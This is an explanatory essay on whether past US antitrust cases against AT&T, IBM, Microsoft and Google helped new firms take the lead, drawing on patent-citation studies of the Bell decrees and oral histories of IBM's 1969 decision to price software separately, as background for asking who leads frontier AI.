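# Do Past Antitrust Cases Against Technology Giants Predict Who Leads Frontier AI?

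## How an antitrust case could change who leads a technology

Since the middle of the twentieth century, the US government has used antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, against four companies that each dominated computing or communications at the time: AT&T, whose Bell System ran the telephone network; IBM, the largest computer maker; Microsoft, whose Windows software ran most personal computers; and Google, the leading search engine. IBM and Microsoft later lost their central place in the industry to younger companies. Google's court cases, which began in 2020, have overlapped with the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some lawyers, economists and politicians think each lawsuit helped the next leader emerge, while others think the lawsuits mattered little.

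### The claim and its denial

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, is the best-known advocate of the view that antitrust causes one company to replace another as the centre of the technology industry. He calls the suits against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft a "trilogy" that kept each monopolist from controlling the technology of the following decade. *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (Alec Stapp, 2020) reprints and disputes Wu's list of beneficiaries, which names Apple, Microsoft, Intel and Dell for the IBM case, modems and AOL for the AT&T case, and Google, Facebook and Amazon for the Microsoft case.

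Some versions of the claim are stronger than others. On that list, the firms need only "owe at least something" to the cases. But in a Vox interview quoted in Truth on the Market's second instalment of *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020), Wu stood by his statement that Apple would not exist without the IBM suit. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, is just as firm in Chicago Booth Review's *Today's Monopolies Are Yesterday's Start-Ups*, calling enforcement against Microsoft "the reason why we have Google and Facebook today". Senator Elizabeth Warren's popular version was that the Microsoft case spared everyone from "being stuck with Bing", Microsoft's search engine. Fortune's *Why Big Tech Needs More Antitrust Enforcement* (2019) points out that Bing launched after Google was already dominant.

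Wu gives his fullest argument in a draft paper, *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*. He argues that a monopolist that controls a bottleneck, such as the telephone wires or the operating system, has a reason to stifle neighbouring businesses that might one day threaten it, and that a lawsuit makes doing so riskier. As evidence, he compares two industries that the government sued hard, computing and telecommunications, with two that it mostly left alone, cars and aircraft. In the 1960s Justice Department lawyers prepared a 104-page complaint to split Chevrolet from General Motors, but the department never filed it. In 1997 the government let Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas. General Motors and Boeing still lead their American industries, while leadership in computing has changed several times since the 1960s. By Wu's figures, aircraft making grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1960 to 2007 and car making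 by 2.4 percent, compared with 6 to 8 percent for telecommunications and 20 percent or more for computing.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How to lose a monopoly*, distinguishes between dominating a product and controlling the industry around it. IBM still dominates mainframes, its large central computers, and their installed capacity has grown more than tenfold since 2000. But IBM lost the attention of investors, programmers and founders, who moved to the personal computer and later to the web. A platform shift of this kind bypasses an incumbent's defences. Stapp adds that such shifts keep coming because the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a new and cheaper class of computer arrives roughly once a decade, whatever the courts are doing. The economist Richard Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, calls the standard stories about the famous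 cases "popular memes" and rejects them as history.

The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Wu credits both antitrust and what he calls technological destiny. Evans accepts that one can at least argue for a link between the Microsoft case and Microsoft's failure to lead on the web. They mainly disagree about whether the incumbent, meaning the company on top when the new platform arrived, could have captured that platform, and whether fear of the government held it back.

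Wu's examples of car and aircraft makers don't settle that. General Motors and Boeing escaped a big lawsuit, but they also never faced anything like the personal computer, and Wu grants that the basics of aircraft technology may have matured by the 1960s. Early smartphones are a better test. Evans observes that Nokia, Palm and the maker of the BlackBerry had no antitrust trouble, yet all failed to adapt after Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. An incumbent can therefore fall without a lawsuit. Wu's best reply is Japan, which protected its computer and telephone champions from competition at home. The same chips and personal computers were available there, yet both industries stayed centralized and an independent software business hardly grew. But Japan differed from the United States in many ways besides antitrust, so the comparison suggests that lawsuits can help new leaders emerge but doesn't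 show how much.

### What the law forbids and what a court can order

The main American antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Price fixing between competitors is illegal in itself, while courts judge most other agreements case by case according to their effects. Section 2 forbids monopolization, even by a company acting alone. *Antitrust Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the government has to show both monopoly power and exclusionary conduct, so having a monopoly is not an offence by itself. Courts usually infer monopoly power from a market share of at least 60 percent protected by high barriers to entry. Exclusionary conduct means keeping rivals out by some means other than a better product or better management. Typical examples are exclusive contracts, selling below cost to ruin a rival, and tying,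 which makes the buyer of one product take another as well. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private companies can all sue.

The market-share threshold has had odd consequences. Wu puts it closer to 70 percent in practice, and notes that IBM had about that share when the government sued it, while General Motors, the larger company, had about 55 percent of its market.

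If the government wins, the court chooses a remedy. Lawyers still use the categories in the Justice Department's *Competition And Monopoly*, although the department withdrew the report in 2009. A structural remedy makes the company sell or split off part of itself. A conduct remedy leaves the company whole and forbids or requires certain behaviour. An access remedy is a conduct remedy that makes the company share assets such as patents, interfaces or data with rivals. The two sides can also settle by consent decree, an agreement that the court enforces like any other order. Any remedy should reopen the opportunity to compete, but in the department's view it should not hand the market to a particular competitor, or even guarantee that competitors appear.

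Breakups are rare. On 7 June 2000, a judge ordered the breakup of Microsoft, the first major antitrust divestiture since the AT&T decree of 1982, according to Crandall (2016), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*. It never took effect. By September 2026 the federal agencies had lost all three of their current attempts to break up large technology companies, by the count in Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

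An antitrust case takes years. The government investigates before it files a complaint. The two sides then exchange documents and testimony, go to trial over whether the company broke the law, argue separately over the remedy, and appeal. The IBM case lasted from 1969 until the government dropped it in 1982. The Microsoft case was faster, with charges in 1998 and the main appeal ruling in 2001. The government filed its search case against Google in October 2020, and in autumn 2026 the two sides were still asking for a date to argue their appeals, as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Computing changes a lot in six years, so much of any effect a case has must come from something other than the final order.

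### Five ways a case could matter

A court-ordered remedy is the easiest to study because the decree has a date and a text, and researchers can check whether the next leader used what it made available. AT&T's 1956 decree, for instance, required the company to license nearly all its existing patents for free.

A company may also change its behaviour to avoid a remedy. Late in 1968, IBM's chief executive decided to charge for software separately from computers, hoping to avoid an antitrust complaint, but the government filed one anyway. Showalter (2025) also treats the decision as a reaction to enforcement pressure. Outsiders can sometimes establish such motives from memoirs and company papers, though often only decades later.

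The restraint effect is the caution of a company that knows it is being watched. In his 2020 chapter *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, Wu reports that during IBM's long trial, lawyers took part in decisions at every level, and the company passed up acquisitions and exclusive contracts that its past behavior would have led people to expect. This effect is hard to prove because the evidence consists of things that did not happen. A company that doesn't buy a promising start-up may have feared the Justice Department, or it may have misjudged the start-up. Manne and Auer (2023) argue that if the fear of antitrust was enough to restrain Microsoft, it should be restraining today's large technology companies too.

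An antitrust case can distract a company's managers so much that they miss an opportunity. This differs from restraint, where the company sees the opportunity and declines it. IBM had to produce more than 30 million pages of documents in its case. Distraction has this effect whether or not the company did anything wrong, which makes it hard to defend as policy. Evans mocks the idea by imagining a judge who openly hopes the defendant will bungle an unrelated product years later. Wu admits that the pressure on IBM may in part simply have made it a weaker competitor.

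Finally, a case can influence investors, employees and business partners. Wu suggests that limits on a monopolist gave investors a reason to fund neighbouring businesses and talented employees a reason to leave and start such businesses, though he presents this as a subject for research and gives no measurements. In *The US Approach to Antitrust Policy in Technology Markets*, the Harvard economist Shane Greenstein describes software makers who watched the Microsoft trial, came to distrust the company, and looked elsewhere when it wanted their help with mobile devices. Such distrust seems a plausible effect of exposure in open court, and it would remain even if the company were acquitted.

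### Why an incumbent might lose anyway

Economists have argued about monopoly and invention for most of a century, mostly without reference to lawsuits. Joseph Schumpeter held in 1942 that large firms with market power are good at innovation because they can pay for research and the hope of monopoly profit makes it worth doing. *Antitrust's High-Tech Exceptionalism* (2021) recounts how antitrust scholars revived his ideas in the late 1990s to argue for leaving technology companies alone. On this view, a lawsuit may weaken the firm best able to build the next technology. Schumpeter also gave economics the phrase "creative destruction" for the process in which new industries sweep away old ones, so Wu can cite him for the opposing view.

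Kenneth Arrow made the opposite case in 1962. He argued that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product because the product replaces some of the profits it already earns, which economists call the replacement effect. Suppose an incumbent earns $10 billion a year, and a new product would earn $12 billion a year and replace the old one. The incumbent gains $2 billion a year by launching it, while a newcomer gains the full $12 billion. If developing the product costs the equivalent of $5 billion a year, only the newcomer has a reason to develop it, and it takes the lead without any court being involved.

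If the incumbent believes that somebody else will launch the product anyway, it expects to lose its $10 billion whatever it does, so its reason to launch is as strong as the newcomer's. The replacement effect is therefore strongest when the incumbent thinks it can delay the new product, for example by shutting the newcomer out of shops or off its operating system. An antitrust case that stopped those tactics would protect the newcomer, as Wu says, but it would also push the incumbent to build the new product itself. Greenstein thinks something like this happened with web browsers, where competition eventually drove Microsoft to make a much better one. So a successful remedy could leave the incumbent in a stronger position for the next contest, which is not what supporters of the succession claim usually have in mind.

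Running a new business inside an old one is also difficult. Stapp relies on the Harvard business scholar Clayton Christensen, who described disruptive products as ones that start out worse than the established product, earn thin margins and appeal to customers whom the incumbent serves badly. Incumbents can sensibly ignore such products for years, until it is suddenly too late. Arrow's monopolist understands the new product and prefers not to launch it, whereas Christensen's managers do not take it seriously. Evans describes a third case, in which the incumbent sees the shift and spends heavily but still fails, because its software, habits and assumptions all suit the earlier machine. The American Action Forum's *Did the Microsoft Antitrust Case Pave the Way for the Tech Revolution?* makes a similar point about Microsoft's early search and chat services.

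### Four questions for each case

An incumbent can fall for many reasons, so a decline that follows an antitrust case is weak evidence that the case caused it. The government also does not choose its targets at random. Wu remarks that monopoly cases tend to involve industries with high growth and high profits, and those are the industries where leadership is most likely to change anyway. A suit against a company at the height of its power will often precede a decline, whether or not the suit caused it. Four questions help to separate a case's influence from coincidence.

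1. Did the change come after the case began to bite? The clock starts when the company learns of the investigation, since IBM acted before the government had filed anything. The change must also come before the new market has settled on its leader.
2. Through which of the five ways did it come? A decree, a documented decision or a lost partner will do for an answer. If nobody can name one, only the sequence is left.
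3. What is the best counterfactual, that is, the most credible account of what would have happened without the case? The useful comparisons are companies that met the same technology and no lawsuit, such as Nokia for Microsoft or the Japanese computer makers for IBM.
4. Would the successor have won anyway? Greenstein believes that Microsoft's new restraint after its trial helped Google to grow, and in the same breath that Google "would have survived without it". Both can be true, and together they support a much smaller claim than Zingales's.

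Even if a case passes all four tests, nobody could have used it to predict the next leader, because a case can make room for a new leader without determining which company that will be. Wu says of the AT&T breakup that nobody intentionally chose the internet economy that followed it. The most prominent victims in these disputes were Control Data in IBM's case, MCI in AT&T's and Netscape in Microsoft's, and none of them went on to lead the industry. The experts in the Microsoft litigation expected the threat to Windows to come from Netscape's browser together with the programming language Java, and an investor who accepted all of Wu's theory in 1998 would have had good reason to buy Netscape. Google, founded in the year the government filed its charges, was not part of the argument.

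## The Bell System, 1956 and 1984: measured effects on innovation

Economists have studied the government's two suits against AT&T with better data than most antitrust cases provide. The first ended in 1956 with AT&T required to license patents royalty-free but not broken up. The second ended in a 1982 settlement that broke up the company in 1984. Together, the cases come close to testing an access remedy and a structural remedy on the same company.

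### How the 1949 suit ended in free patents

In the early 1950s AT&T's operating companies ran most American telephone lines and bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment, using designs from another AT&T arm, Bell Laboratories. On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, accusing it of shutting out other equipment makers through exclusive supply contracts and refusals to license patents. The department sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies.

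None of that happened. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department helped prevent it. Bell Labs had worked on radar during the Second World War and still did weapons research. In 1952 the department helped AT&T get the case frozen because of the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, his Attorney General invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In June 1954 AT&T sent a list whose only major item was patent licensing.

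The consent decree of 24 January 1956 went somewhat further than AT&T's list. Almost any applicant could use the Bell System's existing patents without paying, and could license its later patents at a reasonable royalty. AT&T also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. But it kept Western Electric, and in 1959 a US House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit".

### What inventors did with the patents

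The 1956 decree made 7,820 patents free to use, or 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force. About 42 percent of them mainly concerned telephone equipment. The rest came from war work and basic research, and covered fields such as electronics and machinery where AT&T did not compete. Watzinger and colleagues counted citations to find out whether inventors used the patents more once they were free, since a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on even if they cost nothing to use.

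Economists estimated that the 1956 decree increased other companies' citations of Bell's patents by 17 percent. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited every 1,000 of Bell's patents about 179 times a year. From 1955 to 1960, the figure was 135. That drop doesn't show that the decree did harm, because patents attract fewer citations as they age. To account for aging, the economists matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents that other companies had obtained in the same year and the same class of technology, and that had drawn the same number of citations up to 1949. Citations to this comparison group fell further, from 183 to 119. If citations to Bell's patents had fallen by the same amount, they would have ended at 115 instead of 135, so the estimated effect is 20 more citations a year per 1,000 patents.

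The estimate assumes that citations to Bell's patents would otherwise have followed the same pattern as citations to the comparison group. Nobody can observe that directly, but the timing supports it. The two groups were cited at nearly the same rate until 1954. A gap opened in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license its patents, and closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

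A better check uses four companies that gained nothing from the decree. The decree excluded General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which already had licensing agreements with Bell, and ITT already shared patents with Bell. If rapid growth in Bell's fields explained the increase in citations, these companies should have cited its patents more too, but they didn't. The result also holds when patents that cite IBM or RCA are excluded, since both companies signed licensing decrees of their own in the same few years.

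Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, against 6 percent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales, with a discount for companies that had patents to offer in exchange, and start-ups rarely had many. Watzinger and colleagues value the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion in today's money. They call this an upper bound because it assumes none of those inventions would have appeared without the decree.

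Almost nothing changed in telephone equipment, the market that the government had sued to open. A rival could now copy Bell's designs for free, but it had few customers, because the operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to the network. The economists considered whether ideas for telephone technology had run out by 1956, but Bell's own patenting in the field showed no sign of slowing. They conclude that sharing patents does little against a company that also controls the customers. The version that Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues published in 2020 reports the same difference between telecommunications and other fields.

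### The transistor and Unix

Bell Labs invented the transistor, the switch inside every modern chip, in 1947. In April 1952, with the 1949 lawsuit still pending, Bell invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day symposium on how to make transistors, and 30 of the companies then paid $25,000 each in advance for a licence. Citations to the transistor patents and related ones rose by about 52 percent from 1953. They did not jump again in 1956, when the royalty fell to zero. So the licences Bell offered during the suit seem to have mattered more than the decree, which fits the restraint effect. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the suit with letting the independent chip industry get started.

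Few ordinary patents are comparable to the transistor, and Watzinger and colleagues advise against taking the 52 percent at face value. Bell's motives are also uncertain. Jack Morton, who led its effort to mass-produce transistors, wanted to share the technology so that Bell could benefit from other companies' improvements, and he would have had that reason even without a lawsuit.

Massarotto (2024) traces a longer chain of events from the rule confining AT&T to telecommunications. In the 1970s AT&T's lawyers concluded that it barred the company from selling Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs had written. AT&T licensed it to universities instead and offered no support, so users had to fix problems and share the solutions among themselves. The University of California, Berkeley, produced its own version and built the internet's communication protocols into it. When AT&T later won the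 right to sell Unix commercially, the programmer Richard Stallman announced a free alternative. Linux, which now runs Android phones and Amazon's cloud service, uses the licence he wrote.

This account may well be right, but it has no comparison case. Without the decree, another operating system might have spread through the universities, or AT&T might have sold Unix badly and lost out anyway. AT&T was free to enter computing from 1984 and never led it, although by then other companies had a long head start. The patent study provides stronger evidence because it compares thousands of patents covered by the decree with thousands of similar patents that were not, over the same years.

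### The 1984 breakup

For decades the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated AT&T's long-distance business, tried to let in competitors by making rules. The complaints continued, and in November 1974 the Justice Department sued again, this time under Section 2. It alleged that AT&T had refused to connect rival long-distance carriers to its local networks, refused to connect other companies' equipment, and steered its purchases to Western Electric.

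The trial began in 1981. William Baxter, the Stanford law professor who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, resisted pressure to settle from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration. He believed that a regulated monopolist has a special reason to monopolize related unregulated markets, and that the remedy was to separate the regulated and unregulated businesses. AT&T agreed to a breakup on 8 January 1982, and on 1 January 1984 its local telephone business became seven independent companies, known as the Baby Bells. They had to treat all long-distance carriers equally and could not make equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs.

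The Baby Bells soon bought more of their equipment from suppliers other than Western Electric. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

This decree did not produce a list of freed patents to track, so *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares fields of technology instead. It counts a narrow field as Bell's if the company received at least five patents in it in the decade before the suit, and compares these fields with the other narrow fields in the same broader category. Within digital transmission, for example, data-switching networks count as a Bell field and cryptography does not. Patenting in the two groups moved together from 1970 to 1981. From 1982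 to 1990, US inventors filed 19 percent more patents in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

Other changes in the early 1980s could have raised the patent count. A new federal court made patents more attractive to hold, software became easier to patent, and regulators changed the rules for data services. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore examined research spending by telecommunications companies outside the Bell System and found that it rose from about 4 to about 6 percent of sales in 1983. When they excluded software and data patents, a 16 percent increase remained. They also found a 15 percent rise in oil-related patents after the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. That result is weaker support because early records are patchy, so they had to identify oil-related fields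 from 1930s patents, and a field could have qualified because it had grown.

Many people at the time feared for Bell Labs. The Bell companies did patent less after the settlement, by about 107 patents a year or 24 percent, but they produced about 16 more heavily cited patents a year. Both figures are less certain than the main result because there was only one Bell, so the economists had to construct a comparison from other companies whose patenting had resembled Bell's. For the total count, nearly half of that comparison was IBM, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day AT&T settled.

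One proposed explanation for the increase in invention after the breakup is the replacement effect. For example, Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's management kept it secret because they thought people who feared being recorded would make fewer calls. Inventors also explored a wider range of approaches after the breakup. The number of distinct technologies with at least one new patent grew by 7 percent relative to the comparison fields.

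Start-ups had gained most from the free patents of 1956. After the breakup, 63 percent of the increase came from companies that already held patents, many of them in closely related fields. The breakup seems to have helped firms that were ready to enter but had been unable to reach customers. Some of the firms that benefited were foreign. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that the United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988, so the measured gain in American invention coincided with a loss of American market share.

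### Three thousand other lawsuits

Two decrees against one company are a small sample. *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (Babina, Barkai and colleagues, 2024) covers all 3,055 antitrust suits that the Justice Department brought from 1971 to 2018. Its main analysis is limited to suits over past misconduct in local industries, and uses the first suit against each industry in a state. It compares that industry with the same industry in states where nobody had sued, for instance waste management in Massachusetts with waste management elsewhere. Changes in technology or demand that affect the whole industry cancel out in this comparison. A similar adjustment accounts for changes that affect a whole state, such as population growth.

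After an antitrust suit, employment in the industry rose by 5.4 percent and the number of firms by 4.1 percent, and the gains lasted. Payroll rose faster than employment, which implies higher average wages. Sales rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant, so the authors infer that output rose and prices fell.

The department chooses which cases to bring, and presumably prefers strong ones, so doubling the number of suits would not double the benefit. The comparison could also understate the effect if a suit in one state frightens companies in a neighboring state into behaving better.

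These cases are weak evidence for the succession claim because of the kind of lawsuit involved. Bid rigging, in which supposed competitors agree who will win a contract, appears in 42 percent of all the cases, and in 1982 more than three quarters of the department's suits concerned construction. The employment result holds without the bid-rigging cases, but the paper states that its method cannot assess nationally dominant firms. Road builders in a state with a lawsuit can be compared with road builders in other states, but there was no second IBM in a state without a lawsuit to compare with the first.

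### What the comparisons leave out

All three studies measure a difference between two groups, which is not quite the same as a national gain. If engineers left cryptography for data switching after 1984, patents could move from the comparison group to the Bell fields, and the measured effect would grow even if the total number of patents did not. The rise in research spending suggests that such moves don't explain the whole effect, but it doesn't rule them out. Patents are also a rough measure of invention, because many are worthless and some important ideas are never patented.

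The studies also count patents, jobs and firms without ranking the companies that produced them. A 17 percent rise in citations could occur with or without a change in the industry's leader. AT&T dominated telephone service for 28 years after the decree that the patent study examines. Moore's testimony and the Unix story concern particular companies and products, but they have no comparison group. The best-measured evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that antitrust can increase invention and help new firms, while the claim about which company leads next still depends mostly on narrative.

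### Was Bell too unusual to be a guide?

AT&T was a regulated utility with telephone lines into most American homes, and no technology company today is much like it. The difference matters most for the finding that Bell's own research held up after 1956. Regulators let AT&T earn a set return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut its laboratory when it had to license its old patents for free. An unregulated company might well cut, and Watzinger and colleagues say they would be surprised if Bell's mild reaction were typical. The decree also let AT&T charge royalties on new patents. An order to license future inventions for free would weaken the incentive to make them.

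The rest of the evidence depends less on regulation. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) suggests asking whether a company controls something its rivals need, whether it uses that control to keep them out of related markets, and whether competitors are ready to enter once it stops. Bell met all three conditions. A company that owns an operating system or a search engine might also meet them, at least in some markets, but a company can be very large without meeting them.

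Patent law has also become stronger since the early 1980s, and Watzinger and colleagues suspect that compulsory licensing would have a larger effect now than it did in 1956. That may be true in industries that depend on patents. But a large software company's advantages lie more in its data, its users and its default placement on phones or computers, and neither Bell study measured the effect of a court order to share these.

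## IBM, 1969 to 1982: did the lawsuit create the software and PC leaders?

The government's case against IBM ended without a verdict, settlement or decree. It left no list of freed patents to trace, so historians rely on interviews, memoirs, contracts and the dates of decisions. The argument that the case made room for new leaders rests on two claims. The first is that the threat of a lawsuit led IBM to stop giving software away, which let an independent software industry grow. The second is that the lawsuit kept IBM from controlling the personal computer (PC), which let Microsoft and Intel take the lead. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

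### From the 1956 decree to the withdrawal of the case

In 1936 IBM lost a Supreme Court case over making customers buy its punched cards along with its tabulating machines. The government sued again in 1952, when IBM had about 90 percent of the tabulating market, and the two sides settled on 25 January 1956, the day after the AT&T decree. The IBM decree required the company to sell its machines as well as lease them, license its patents at reasonable rates, and sell enough card presses to competitors to bring its share of punched cards below half within seven years. Langlois writes that Thomas Watson Jr., who became chief executive that year, saw the decree as a victory. He expected electronic computers to replace tabulating machines, and IBM was free to build them, while AT&T had agreed to stay out of that business. Picker (2019) suggests in *The Arc of Monopoly* that by keeping AT&T out,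 the government may have removed IBM's most technologically sophisticated potential rival.

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of large and small computers that could run the same programs. It sold so well that by 1967 IBM was the most valuable company in the United States. One price covered the computer, the software, training and help from IBM's engineers. The Justice Department began investigating IBM in January 1967. Press reports at the time put IBM's share of the computer market at about 70 percent, with Honeywell next at 7.4 percent.

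In 1968 Control Data, a maker of very fast scientific computers, sued IBM for monopolization. It accused IBM of, among other things, announcing machines that did not really exist to stop customers from buying Control Data's. *Captured Innovation* dates the suit to 1969 but also describes it as five years old when it ended in January 1973, which fits 1968 better. On 6 December 1968 IBM announced that it planned to change how it charged for software. On 17 January 1969, the last business day of the Johnson administration, the government sued IBM. It objected to IBM's single price for hardware and software, among other practices, and asked the court to break the company up. On 23 June 1969 IBM put separate prices on 17 programs and cut its hardware prices by 3 percent. IBM therefore announced the change about six weeks before the government sued, but almost two years after the government's investigation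 began.

Competitors kept IBM in court throughout the 1970s. Telex, which sold equipment to attach to IBM's computers, sued in January 1972 and won $259.5 million the next year, but an appeals court overturned the award in 1975. Memorex sued over disk drives in December 1973 and lost. Control Data did better, settling for the right to buy IBM's Service Bureau Corporation, which sold computing as a service, for $16 million, about a quarter of its market value. In return, Control Data gave up a database of IBM's alleged offences that the Justice Department had hoped to use at trial, which IBM promptly destroyed.

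The government's trial began in 1975 and lasted six years. One government witness testified for more than six months, and IBM called 856 witnesses. On 8 January 1982, the day AT&T settled, William Baxter of the Justice Department declared the case "without merit" and dropped it. IBM had launched its PC the year before.

### Why IBM began to charge for software

Burton Grad was one of three people who planned IBM's software prices in the winter of 1969. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Burton Grad (IBM)* (2007), he recalls that a manager named Archie McGill had already tried to persuade the company to sell programs. McGill's team studied the idea in about 1967 and again, more thoroughly, in 1968. Senior management refused both times, reasoning that IBM lost no computer customers by giving programs away and might lose some by charging.

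Within months of the second refusal, Watson decided to charge. Grad attributes the change to legal advice that customers who had received less help than others for the same price could sue, and that competitors could sue too, because the single price tied software to hardware. Two of Watson's advisers, both former senior Justice Department lawyers, thought a voluntary change would head off a government suit. Hugh Williams, who planned the prices with Grad, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985) that IBM acted "primarily to avoid a Justice Department suit" and would have waited another five years if it could.

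This is unusually good evidence of a motive. IBM's managers considered the same proposal three times in about two years and accepted it only when the lawyers pressed them. Grad's and Williams's accounts agree with Watson's memoir, which Wu cites, and none of the three had an obvious reason to credit the government.

Langlois accepts that the threat of a lawsuit hurried IBM, but thinks IBM would have charged for software anyway. He quotes Watts Humphrey, a senior IBM engineer involved in the decision, who wrote that management wanted the change "for competitive reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit". Programming was taking up a growing share of IBM's costs. Rivals had also begun to sell equipment that worked with System/360, and IBM had no way to charge those rivals' customers for its software. Franklin Fisher, an economist who worked for IBM on the case, and two co-authors went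 further and denied that antitrust was the reason.

IBM's actions in 1969 don't fit the second of Langlois's pressures very well. The company put prices on 17 programs but kept giving away its operating systems, the software that runs the computer, arguing that the hardware was useless without them. Grad thinks this was a mistake, because it helped the makers of IBM-compatible computers, whose customers could use the free operating system. IBM did not charge for all its operating systems until the late 1970s. If it had worried mainly about rivals' customers using its software for nothing, it would probably have charged for operating systems first. Its choice makes more sense if it wanted a legal defence, since it could then keep giving away whatever its lawyers thought they could justify.

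Rising programming costs are still a plausible reason IBM would eventually have charged for software. Williams's estimate of a five-year delay is the only one from someone who was there, and he mentioned it in passing.

Williams named Control Data's private suit and the prospect of a government suit as the threats that moved IBM to drop its single price, which differs somewhat from the popular story of "the IBM lawsuit." Wu and Showalter and Edelson argue that the government's suit mattered later, because IBM could not return to a single price while it was on trial. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence that IBM wanted to return to one. Two of the 17 programs, the database system IMS and the transaction system CICS, were eventually worth billions of dollars to IBM, so it soon had a commercial reason to keep charging.

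### The software companies that already existed

Applied Data Research was an independent software company by the end of 1968, although Showalter and Edelson write that, to their knowledge, the United States had none at that time. Their own article reports that the company applied for a patent on a sorting program in 1965 and received it in 1968, the first patent for software, and lists it among the companies that sued IBM in 1969. In *Memoirs of a Software Pioneer*, Goetz (2002) describes how Applied Data Research and other companies struggled to compete with IBM before IBM began to charge for software.

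Grad also says that by about 1967 Applied Data Research was selling Autoflow, a company called Hankins was trying to sell a payroll package, and, as he remembers it, Informatics was offering Mark IV, a tool for developing applications. Other companies wrote programs to order or sold computer time. One of them, C-E-I-R, had such good software for planning problems in the oil industry that IBM accepted a new version of it as compensation for a cancelled computer order. But Grad says nobody was making money from software products yet.

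The existence of these software companies counts against Showalter and Edelson's account and supports Wu's. Wu calls the early software business a cottage industry and argues that small firms surviving beside a monopolist's free product are a sign that a larger market could grow there. The business model existed, but it lacked customers willing to pay for something IBM included with the machine.

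Events after 1969 partly support this. In the 1985 Computer History Museum interview, Grad and Williams said that several independent companies did well with database software, which IBM had begun to charge for. Nobody had become a serious competitor in IBM mainframe operating systems, which IBM gave away for another decade. CICS was an exception, because IBM charged for it from the start and still had almost no competition. Outsiders also took programs that had once been free, added features and sold them.

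IBM gave outside programmers another opening by accident. Its systems engineers helped customers plan how to use their computers. IBM began charging for the engineers' time based on interviews in which they said they did no programming, but they spent perhaps 20 or 30 percent of their time on it. Customers refused to pay IBM's rates for programming and hired other companies instead.

By 1980, according to Showalter and Edelson, there were more than 6,000 software companies, and sales of packaged software had passed $2.7 billion. Separate pricing can't explain all of that growth. Thousands of businesses had compatible System/360 computers, so software makers could sell the same program to many customers. Around 1969, companies also began to move from batch programs, which process a pile of work in one run, to online programs, which people use interactively, and they needed a lot of new software.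 Grad and Williams agreed that this move and separate pricing arrived together by coincidence.

The software market took a long time to become large. Eighteen years after IBM's announcement, American companies took in $5.9 billion from packaged software and $14.2 billion from programming services, by figures that Wu quotes. Langlois says a major packaged software industry emerged only with the PC. IBM was the largest supplier of software and services in the 1970s and 1980s. In September 1969, analysts in a *Barron's* story headed "Unbundle of Joy" had already described IBM as having created profitable new markets that it could easily dominate.

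Some of the most successful new companies owed more to opportunities IBM passed up than to its prices. Five German engineers founded SAP after IBM cancelled their project, and Oracle's founders built a database on an idea that an IBM researcher had published and IBM was slow to turn into a product.

In *Antitrust in High-Tech Industries*, Crandall and Jackson compare the IBM, AT&T and Microsoft cases. They conclude that new technology changed all three markets and that litigation apparently did not bring it about (reprinted in Technology Liberation Front's *Did Antitrust Really Make a Difference in Major High Tech Cases*, 2011). Wu replies that they mention separate pricing as one of the government's goals but not that IBM adopted it. That is a serious omission, and Wu has the stronger argument on software. But Crandall and Jackson also argue that the government could not foresee how technology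 would develop, which is harder to answer. Nobody drafting the complaint could have had the PC in mind, and according to Truth on the Market, more than half of the practices at issue when the trial began involved products that had not existed in 1969.

### How outsiders came to supply the PC

IBM paid little attention to personal computers until the end of the 1970s, because most buyers were hobbyists and gamers. Then office workers, including some at IBM's customers, began buying the Apple II to run VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet. According to *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012), Bill Lowe, who ran a small IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, proposed a PC to the committee that made IBM's main decisions. He argued that personal computers would soon be sold to IBM's customers, that they threatened its terminal sales, and that IBM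 might lose control of technical standards if it waited. None of the reasons the paper lists for IBM's entry into the market concerns antitrust.

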